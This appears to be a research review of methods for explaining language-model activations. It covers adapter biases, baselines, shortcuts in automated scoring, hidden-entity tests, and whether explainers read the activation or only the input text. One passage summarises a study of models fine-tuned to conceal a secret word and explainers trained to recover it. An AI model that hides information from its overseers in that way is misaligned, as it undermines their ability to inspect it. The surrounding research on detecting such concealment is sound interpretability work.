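When the bias is added alongside the scale factor, this method attributes the whole change to the bias. Some of that change may come from an interaction between the two, if the bias lets the model use αh in a way it otherwise could not. A bias-only adapter, f(h) = b, would show how low the loss can go without the vector, but Pepper and colleagues do not report one.

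Even an exact figure for the loss would overstate how much format matters to the label's accuracy. The loss is an average over all the tokens in a label, and many are predictable from style alone, including the closing quotation mark and the end-of-turn token. In a ten-token label, for example, eight tokens might reflect style and two might name the subject.

| Explainer | Probability of each style token | Probability of each subject token | Loss |
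|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.8% | 0.8% | 4.83 |
| Knows the style only | 50% | 1% | 1.48 |
| Knows the style and reads the vector | 50% | 30% | 0.80 |

Style accounts for 3.35 of the 4.03 points of improvement, or 83%. But the style-only explainer gives every vector the same label, so its labels can't distinguish one vector from another.

In the retrieval test, an adapter with only a bias would produce the same label for all 4,964 held-out topics. That label could rank the right document first for at most one topic, a recall at one of 0.02%. The untrained baseline, which scales the vector but adds no bias, reached 1.3% with six scales to choose from. The scalar affine adapter, which uses both a scale and a bias, reached 79.4%. The bias seems to be necessary for this result but nearly useless alone, so assigning it a percentage of the credit makes little sense.

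#### What the bias contains

A zero vector shows the bias directly, since f(0) = b at any injection scale. These are each adapter's most probable labels.

| Model | Training data | Label for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | "references to specific locations and their characteristics" |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Goodfire | "The assistant is providing a list of options or alternatives" |
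| Llama-3.1-8B | Topics | "the Russian composer who wrote the opera Eugene Onegin" |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Topics | "the 1960s British rock band that pioneered psychedelic rock" |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Topics | "the 1976 outbreak of the Ebola virus in Zaire" |

The adapters trained on SAE labels default to broad categories, while those trained on topics default to particular subjects. Random samples show the same tendencies. Llama's topic adapter tends towards Russian writers and Soviet film-makers, Qwen-7B's towards popular music, and Qwen-14B's towards science and history. A specific answer from a topic adapter is therefore not evidence that the vector contained anything specific.

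The experiment with capitalised training labels separates the bias from the vector more gradually. These are the full results for the 1,000 test latents.

| Injection scale | Labels in capitals | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

Between scales of 0.5 and 1.3, the hit rate more than triples while nearly every label stays in capitals. The bias is the same at every scale, so the increase must come from the stronger vector. At a scale of 3.4, most labels have lost the trained format, but the hit rate is only about four points below its peak. A label's style and subject therefore come largely from different parts of the input.

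The labels also change style at a similar scale for most latents. For 63% of latents, the labels were in capitals at the four smallest scales and not at the two largest. Nearly all the others switched one step earlier or later. When Pepper and colleagues accepted only labels in capitals, the best choice among the scales still gave a hit rate of 51.1%, compared with 60.7% when they accepted any label.

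The bias conveys more than capitalisation. It may also carry a general instruction to describe a concept, which would help the model with any vector. An experiment on all 32 layers of Llama fits this idea. One adapter trained on Llama Scope latents from every layer had a hit rate of 65.7%, slightly better than the 64.7% for 32 adapters that each specialised in one layer. The untrained baseline reached 41.0%. These rates come from a lenient test, in which one hit among four texts was enough. Pepper and colleagues suggest that directions keep much of their meaning from layer to layer, or that the bias mostly steers the model towards useful descriptions, whatever the layer.

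### Baselines that isolate one explanation

A good set of baselines separates the possible reasons for a high score. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) uses each control to isolate exactly one rival explanation. In its experiments on moving activations between models, random vectors of the same length reduced accuracy to zero, which ruled out vector length alone as the explanation. Vectors from the wrong examples also failed, so the remaining signal depended on matching each vector to its own example.

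Applied to learned explainers, the rule leads to the following list.

| Baseline | What a higher score than the baseline shows | In the central study? |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained injection | Training helped | Yes |
| Zero vector | The explainer does more than write a typical label | Sample labels only, no scores |
| Shuffled vectors | The label depends on this particular vector | No |
| Nearest labelled neighbour | The explainer does more than copy a similar training example | No |

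A linear probe baseline shows whether generating text with a language model adds anything to a simpler readout, and a prompted description estimates the best achievable score. Fine-tuning the language model with LoRA shows how much lower the score is when the model stays frozen and only an adapter is trained. This comparison provides little evidence about whether either explainer uses the vector, because a fine-tuned model can learn the style of the training labels at least as easily as an adapter can.

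A shuffled-vector baseline is easy to run because it requires no new labels. The experimenter scores the label generated from one item's vector against another item's answer. Unlike the zero vector, this control keeps the full variety of the explainer's output, including the subjects it produces most often. For latents, the experimenter reassigns the finished labels at random, and the reassigned labels should go through the same best-of-six selection as the real ones.

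*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found that the nearest-neighbour baseline is harder to beat than untrained injection on agreement with reference labels. On held-out topics, its recall at one would be near zero because the copied label belongs to a different topic, so copying cannot explain the adapter's 82.9%. Copying could score higher on recall at 100, since a neighbouring topic's label might easily bring the correct document into the top 100.

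A linear probe is a simple function trained to predict a known property directly from an activation vector. For topics, the probe could be a linear map from the vector to the search system's embedding of the correct document. If this map retrieved held-out topics as well as the adapter does, the vectors would still contain the topics, but the language model's ability to interpret them would add little to the score.

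De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) show how informative several of these baselines are together in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. They trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B to write text that strongly activates any direction. One test used steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards a concept. A judge model read eight texts written from each vector and chose the concept from ten candidates.

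| Source of the eight texts | 334 text concepts | 119 persona behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Untrained model, same vector | 19.5% | 13.2% |
| Trained model, another concept's vector | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Real texts that express the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |

Random guessing would give 10%. The shuffled texts probably score lower because the judge recognises that they are about something else. Their low scores show that the trained model's success depends on having the right vector, which the comparison with the untrained model cannot show. The real texts set a ceiling, and the trained model comes within four points of it on text concepts but not on persona behaviours.

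De Schamphelaere and colleagues also measured how much an untrained model uses an injected vector. They scored its texts by the cosine similarity between the resulting activations and the target vector. Injecting the vector, Patchscopes-style, raised the similarity by only 0.04 to 0.06 over text written with no injection, so the untrained model used the vector only slightly.

### Prompted descriptions as a ceiling

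An adapter's score might rise with model size simply because larger models know more about the topics. Pepper and colleagues controlled for this by using an ordinary prompt to ask each model to describe a topic without using the topic's name, any part of the name or obvious synonyms. The description had to be specific enough for someone to guess the topic. They then used the description as a query in the same search over about 50,000 documents.

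The test covered four sizes of Qwen-2.5. The adapter results use one label per vector and average over the middle half of each model's layers. Both columns of scores are recall at 100.

| Model size | Prompted description | Trained adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 93.4% | 74.4% | 19 |
| 14B | 97.6% | 77.2% | 20 |
| 32B | 97.6% | 81.4% | 16 |
| 72B | 97.7% | 84.8% | 13 |

Untrained injection stayed below 2% at every size. Pepper and colleagues conclude that self-interpretation improves faster than the models' underlying knowledge of the topics.

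From 14B upwards, the results support this. The prompted descriptions hardly improve, while the adapter's failure rate falls by a third, from 22.8% to 15.2%. Over the whole range, from 7B to 72B, the conclusion depends on the measure. The gap in percentage points will tend to shrink whenever the adapter improves, because the prompted descriptions start at 93.4% and have little room to rise. But the prompted descriptions improve more in failure rate, which falls by two-thirds, from 6.6% to 2.3%, while the adapter's falls by about 40%.

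The adapters for wider models also have more parameters, which could explain some of the trend. But the 14B and 32B adapters are the same size, and recall at 100 still rose by four points from the 14B model to the 32B model. At its single best layer, however, the 32B model had lower recall at one than the 14B model (32.3% against 39.9%). Pepper and colleagues suggest that the later layers of the 32B model may mainly refine its output. The steady improvement with size therefore holds for the average over layers, but may not hold for the best layer.

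The prompted description's score is also not a strict upper limit for the adapter. The description must avoid the topic's name, but the adapter may use it, and every document in the index begins with that name. With one label, the adapter for Llama-3.1-8B had a recall at 100 of 98.4%, higher than the prompted descriptions of any Qwen model. This comparison is only suggestive because no upper limit has been published for Llama. A second prompted description that may include the name would give a higher and fairer limit.

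### The hidden-entity test

Each training vector represents a single latent or topic, but a user may want to read an ordinary activation vector, which mixes many things. Pepper and colleagues tested this case with two-step questions. Given "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answers "Athens". Neither the prompt nor the answer mentions Plato, who connects the two and is called the bridge entity.

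They kept the questions from TwoHopFact, a public dataset, for which the model could name the bridge entity when asked directly and could also answer the full question without writing out any reasoning. This left 5,546 questions, 12% of the dataset, from which they sampled 500. For each question, they took the activation vectors at 32 layers and about 20 token positions and generated ten descriptions of each vector, for a total of about 6,400 descriptions per question and 3.2 million overall. A method succeeded on a question if at least one description contained the bridge entity's name or an alias.

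| Method | Questions on which it found the entity |
|---|---|
| Scalar affine adapter trained on topics | 91.0% |
| Scalar affine adapter trained on Llama Scope labels | 66.4% |
| Untrained baseline | 56.4% |

Training the adapter on topics cut the number of missed entities from 218 to 45, and the untrained baseline succeeded on only two questions that this adapter failed. The adapter trained on SAE labels often described the current word instead of anything the model might have inferred, which makes sense because many latents represent individual words.

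However, counting a single mention in 6,400 descriptions as success is generous. On the 280 questions where both the topic adapter and the untrained baseline succeeded, the entity appeared in 4.26% of the adapter's descriptions and 0.38% of the baseline's, or about 273 and 24 descriptions per question. The adapter mentioned the entity about eleven times as often, but someone who didn't already know the answer would still have to pick it out from thousands of descriptions that don't mention it.

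#### Lucky mentions

With 6,400 descriptions, even a very rare lucky mention of the entity can become likely. If each description independently had probability q of naming the entity by luck, the chance of at least one mention would be 1 − (1 − q)⁶⁴⁰⁰.

| Probability of a lucky mention in one description | Chance of at least one in 6,400 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99% |

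The untrained baseline does not control for this, because it tends to write dictionary definitions, while the topic adapter has learned to write about particular people, places and works. Given a zero vector, for example, the adapter describes Tchaikovsky. The adapter would probably name more bridge entities by chance than the baseline, even if both decoded the vectors equally well.

The right control is to search each question's descriptions for the bridge entity of a different question. The substitute should belong to the same category and be about as famous, since an author's name is more likely than a city's to appear by accident among descriptions of authors. If a method finds its own entities on a share D of questions and the mismatched ones on a share m, an estimate of its success without luck is

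(D − m) / (1 − m).

With D at 91%, a mismatch rate of 10% would leave 90%, and a rate of 60% would leave 78%. Pepper and colleagues do not report this control, which would only require another search through the 3.2 million existing descriptions.

Wrong answers can appear often in generated descriptions. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. They used a trained explainer to describe how each model's activations differed from the original model's, and counted a word as found if it appeared in any of four descriptions. For Qwen2.5-7B, "book" appeared in 40% of the cases where the secret was a different word. Most other wrong words were rare, so a single average across words would have hidden the problem. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) estimates a similar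 noise floor by checking descriptions of one family of altered models against the answers for another.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues applied such a correction to 92 questions with an unstated bridge entity. For each question, a judge checked eight texts for the correct entity and then for another question's entity. The score was the rate for the correct entity minus the rate for the other one. Their trained model scored 51.1% and Patchscopes 8.7%. The texts came from a different model and dataset, but the result suggests that trained methods can find hidden entities in far fewer than 6,400 attempts, even after correcting for chance.

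One of Pepper and colleagues' examples is also evidence against luck. The question begins "The author of the novel Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair", and the bridge entity is Pablo Neruda. Their online summary gives the results for every layer and token. None of the adapter's 1,920 descriptions of the first six tokens, up to "Twenty", named Neruda. At one of the special tokens after the question, all ten descriptions at each layer from 14 to 26 named him, and lucky mentions would not cluster like this. The aggregate results cannot provide the same check, because they aligned the questions at the first position where either method detected the entity, which guarantees low rates before that point.

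Even after a correction for luck, an activation might evoke the entity by simple association. The title of Neruda's book might evoke him whether or not the model uses him to work out the answer. Blasi Núñez and colleagues addressed a similar problem in word analogies, where they added and subtracted the activations for three words and checked whether the description named the fourth. They repeated the analysis only on cases where the third word's activation never evoked the answer by itself. At the position of the word itself, the success rate was still 77% to 82%, compared with 80% to 87% for all cases. For the hidden-entity test, one could run the book's title in a prompt that asks nothing about its author and see how often the adapter names Neruda.

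## Can a score be high when the label or the activation was not used?

A judge can answer correctly without using the label if the test items give away the answers. An explainer can write a good description without using the activation if it can infer what to write from the text that produced the activation. To check for either problem, researchers can replace the label or activation with one that belongs to something else and see whether the score falls.

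### Answering without the label

In fuzzing, a judge decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit a label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen examined the fuzzing items that Neuronpedia stores for 500 random latents of GPT-2 small, along with 1,001 scoring runs by language-model judges. Each passage is 17 tokens long. The software cuts activating passages around the latent's strongest activation, so in 91.3% of them this peak falls on the ninth token, the centre, and is marked. Non-activating passages have no peak, so the software picks the positions to mark with a random number generator that it resets to the same starting point each time. These positions almost never include the centre.

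A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked therefore reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models. Counting the marks instead gave 0.969. Neither rule uses the label or the words of the passage. Counting works because activating passages have 1.9 marks on average and the others have 3.6. The averages differ because the software marks only the stronger activations in the first group but bases the number of marks in the second on all active tokens.

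Neuronpedia did not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the version of the code that the site probably used. Only the positions in the non-activating passages depend on that guess. If those positions were truly random, the centre would have a mark in about a fifth of these passages, and the centre rule's score would drop to 0.880. That would still be above the judges' average, but the rule would score higher on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The counting rule does not use positions, so its score would stay at 0.969.

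There is a simple limit on what such rules can achieve. If P₊ and P₋ are the distributions of the marks in activating and non-activating passages, the best balanced accuracy from the marks alone is

½ (1 + TV(P₊, P₋)),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Drawing both sets of marks from one distribution would hold every such rule to 0.5. Chen derived this remedy but has not built items that use it.

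Simulation data can have similar shortcuts. On Neuronpedia's passages, predicting activity only at the centre token gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations. OpenAI's 2023 neuron data lists each neuron's five strongest passages first. A rule that predicts activity throughout those five passages scored 0.227 over 400 neurons, while GPT-4's predictions from the labels scored 0.160.

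### Did the judges take the shortcut?

These rules show that a judge could ignore the label, but not that any judge did. GPT-4, for instance, could not have used the order of the passages because it never saw it. For the fuzzing judges, the most direct evidence comes from activating passages with no mark at the centre. The centre rule rejects all 11 of these, but three language models each accepted 9 or 10. That suggests they were not following the rule, though 11 passages is a very small sample.

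For a fairer test, Chen cut 64-token windows from ordinary web text for 49 latents and placed the peaks at random positions. The best fixed-position rule then scored only 0.015 on simulation. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over a list of answers, scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels taken from other latents. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with the swapped ones. Both models were clearly using the labels, but the result doesn't establish how judges behave in fuzzing, which is a different task.

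Jev had scored 0.478 on the stored passages for the same latents, so the older data may well inflate scores. Some of the gap could also come from differences between the two sets in length and in their mix of passages. The order of the latents changed less. Jev's two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.732, higher than the 0.512 between its scores on stored passages and those of the position rule. A test with a criterion fixed in advance did not show that the shortcut reordered the latents. This is only moderately reassuring, because on artificial rankings the criterion did not detect a distortion until the position cue had a weight of about 60%.

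A scorer that learns from data with shortcuts is more likely to score high without using the label than one that only reads a prompt. Chen trained a small model on the stored passages to predict which tokens activate a latent. It scored 0.526 on new latents, while a version trained without labels scored 0.438. On the windows of ordinary web text, the version with labels fell to 0.193.

Choosing between labels for one latent is harder than ranking latents. Most of the 49 latents had two labels on Neuronpedia. When Chen split a latent's test passages in half, a different label scored best in each half 25% to 31% of the time. Picking the best of six labels by a score on stored text therefore requires many passages.

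### Which of these problems does generation scoring escape?

Generation scoring uses no marks, cropped passages or judge, so two labels for one latent can differ in hit rate only through the texts generated from them. A high score comes closest to being independent of the label when the latent is active on almost any text. Scoring that latent with labels borrowed from other latents would reveal this, because they would also get high hit rates.

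Pepper and colleagues' detection results also avoid the mark shortcuts, because detection shows passages without marks, but some test passages may have been used to write the reference labels. Chen found that the current version of the scoring software Pepper and colleagues used draws examples for the labelling model and for the test with the same random seed, so 10 of every latent's 50 test passages also went to the labelling model. Pepper and colleagues took their reference labels from elsewhere, but Neuronpedia supplied both the Llama Scope labels and the test passages. If the passages used for labelling and testing overlapped, the test favoured the reference labels, and the adapter's tie in detection at 8B would understate its quality.

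### Formulas that miss a wrong label

A judge can use the label properly and still produce a misleading score, because the formula that turns its answers into a score may be insensitive to some mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 formulas by damaging correct labels. The missing-labels test imitates a label that is too narrow by removing the label from a random half of the texts it applies to. The extra-labels test imitates a label that is too broad by doubling the number of texts the label is applied to. A formula passes if the score falls noticeably for more than 90% of units in both tests.

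Suppose that 10 texts out of 10,000 activate a latent.

| Label | Precision | Recall | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fits only 5 of the 10 texts | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Fits all 10 and 10 others | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.67 |

Balanced accuracy barely drops for the broad label, because its 10 mistakes are a tiny share of the 9,990 inactive texts. Precision does not drop at all for the narrow label. In the experiments, balanced accuracy fell noticeably for 54% of units in the extra-labels test, and precision for 46% in the missing-labels test. F1, Pearson correlation and three other formulas passed both tests.

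F1's advantage depends partly on how the texts are sampled. Correlation passed on a uniform sample but failed when half the texts were drawn from the most strongly activating ones. Detection tests similarly oversample activating passages, so F1 loses much of its sensitivity to broad labels in those tests.

The hit rate in generation scoring estimates precision, so it can be high even when a label is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining precision on generated text with recall on existing text. Pepper and colleagues ran both kinds of test, but chose the labels for each separately.

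The weakness matters less when wrong labels are about a different subject. In a second experiment, on units with known concepts, the researchers measured how well each formula ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. Precision scored 0.80, close to F1's 0.81, while recall scored 0.67 and correlation 0.88. A hit rate should therefore be fairly good at detecting labels about the wrong subject, but much worse at distinguishing a correct label from a narrower version of it.

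### Good labels for a model that has learned nothing

Comparing scores against those for shuffled labels does not catch every meaningless result. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Llama-3.1-70B then labelled the latents and judged the labels. For the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), fuzzing scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one.

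The labels were often correct. A random network can represent a word similarly each time it appears, so an SAE can find a latent for "trainers" or "papers". A label that names the word then describes the latent well. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, which destroys this consistency, scores fell to near chance.

They also measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens:

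H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is token i's share of the latent's total activation in its strongest passages. H is 0 for a latent that is active on a single token. It tended to be lower in the random models, and in the trained models it rose with depth. Only the trained model had latents that combined a wide spread of tokens with a high score. Heap and colleagues accordingly do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models, only that average scores fail to show it.

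This study used the same family of scoring software. If its items contained cues similar to the mark shortcuts, the near-chance result indicates that the judge did not use them.

Generation scoring would probably also fail to separate trained from random models, since text about "papers" will contain the word and activate the latent. This does not undermine Pepper and colleagues' comparison of labels for the same latents in a trained model, but it leaves open whether their adapters improve mainly on single-word latents or also on more abstract ones. Reporting hit rates separately for low and high H would answer that.

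### How far pipeline settings move scores

Even a sound test gives different results with different settings. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the labelling and scoring pipeline at a time to see whether the same latents kept their scores. As with paraphrased labels, they estimated the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. When the estimate is near or below 0, a latent's first score is almost no help in predicting its second. Each cell gives the result for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

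| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Labelling model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |

Simulation scores changed substantially when new examples were drawn from the same corpus. For Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance in these scores, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Some of the difference between corpora may be genuine, because a latent for program code will behave differently on Wikipedia. But even between two general collections, the Pile and C4, the ten latents with the best simulation scores overlapped no more than expected by chance.

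Averages varied much less, with Pythia's mean detection score staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. This supports comparisons like Pepper and colleagues', which average over a thousand or more latents and use the same latents for every method. It counts against comparing their F1 with a figure from another paper, or relying on one latent's score. Generation scoring avoids the choice of corpus but adds a writer, a prompt and a threshold, and nobody has measured how sensitive it is to those.

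An unsuitable split of the data can also make scores too low. In an informal test from May 2026 on 40 latents of Gemma 3 27B, all three labelling methods scored near chance in detection and fuzzing. The experimenter had written labels from each latent's five strongest passages and tested them on the next ten. The experimenter later judged this split inadequate because the weaker passages often had little to do with the strongest.

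### Describing the text instead of the activation

An explainer can also give a correct answer that it didn't read from the activations. For example, an explainer might be given a model's activations on a sentence about the United States and correctly answer that the currency is the dollar. It may have read "dollar" from the activations, or it may have read only the country and filled in the currency from what it learned in training.

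*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) shows that success on a common benchmark of questions about currencies, sports, companies and similar facts does not require access to the activations. The paper compares Patchscopes and LIT, a trained explainer that receives the activations at every token, with an ordinary model that saw only the input text and the question. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LIT and the text-only model both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. For Ministral-8B, the text-only model averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%.

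The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. Given only these imperfect reconstructions, plain Llama again averaged 64%. An explainer could therefore do as well as LIT by recovering the text and using it to answer the question.

To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned the target model, but not the explainer, on biographies of invented people. In the first version, names gave clues to attributes such as nationality, and LIT identified the country 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the attributes among the names, this fell to 3%. With wholly invented attributes, LIT and Patchscopes both scored 0% on all six questions, although the target model had learned the facts.

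In the reverse test, the researchers taught the explainer about the invented people and gave it activations from a target that knew nothing about them. Averaged over the six questions, LIT scored 27% and Patchscopes 37%, compared with 24% and 35% when the target did know the facts. The target's knowledge made no visible difference to the answers.

These tests may be harder than they seem, because a linear probe trained directly on the knowledgeable target's activations averaged only about 25% on questions with at most ten possible answers. The facts may have been hard to read at those positions by any method, in which case the explainers are not the only cause of the poor results.

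*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports a similar problem in experiments where models predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input embeddings did as well as the models. When the researchers made the labels independent of the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

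### Does the objection apply to SAE directions?

The concern raised by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues largely doesn't apply to labels generated from decoder directions. They used activations from particular texts, whereas a decoder direction has no input text for an explainer to reconstruct. In Pepper and colleagues' experiments, the frozen target model is also the explainer, so there is no difference in knowledge between the two. The explainer could still make up a plausible label from limited information about the vector. Generation scoring partly guards against this, because text about a made-up subject will usually fail to activate the latent.

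The objection applies to topic vectors, because the prompt usually contains the topic's name. It also applies to the hidden-entity test, although the prompt there doesn't contain the name. Pepper and colleagues kept only questions whose bridge entity the model could name, so a system given the text would find the entity in nearly every case, while the adapter found it in 91%.

The adapter can add information about where and when the entity appears inside the model, which the text alone cannot supply. But an activation might encode only "the person who wrote *The Republic*", with the explainer's own later layers producing "Plato". One way to check would be to fine-tune the target model to attribute the book to someone else, and keep the original model as the explainer. If the descriptions included the new author's name, that information must have come from the activation.

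### Controls that rule out the text

Comparing two models on the same text comes close to that design. Blasi Núñez and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which pair an explainer with a second model that turns each description v back into a vector ẑ. Training rewards

r = −2(1 − cos(z, ẑ)),

where z is the original vector, so a description that ignored z would generally earn little.

In the secret-word experiment, the prompts never mentioned the secret, and the fine-tuned model and the original model received the same text, so a text-only system would have no evidence of the word. The word was easiest to recover at tokens before the user's message.

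The researchers then trained the explainer further, rewarding it for naming the secrets of six models, and tested it on seven others. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while the shares that named other models' secrets mostly stayed below 2%. The explainer had therefore learned more than to mention concrete nouns. For Gemma-3-12B, the share that named the right word rose less, from 5.9% to 10.0%.

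Their word analogies are a further check, because the combined vector does not come from any single text. In an analogy such as "king − man + woman", the descriptions almost never named the subtracted word. At the word's own position, descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words named the answer in 91% to 95% of cases, more often than descriptions overall, so the explainer was not just moving from an input word to a related one.

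The secrets and the analogy answers are all ordinary words that the explainer already knew, so these successes don't contradict the failures on invented people. An explainer may read a familiar concept from an activation and yet be unable to report a fact that only the target model has learned.
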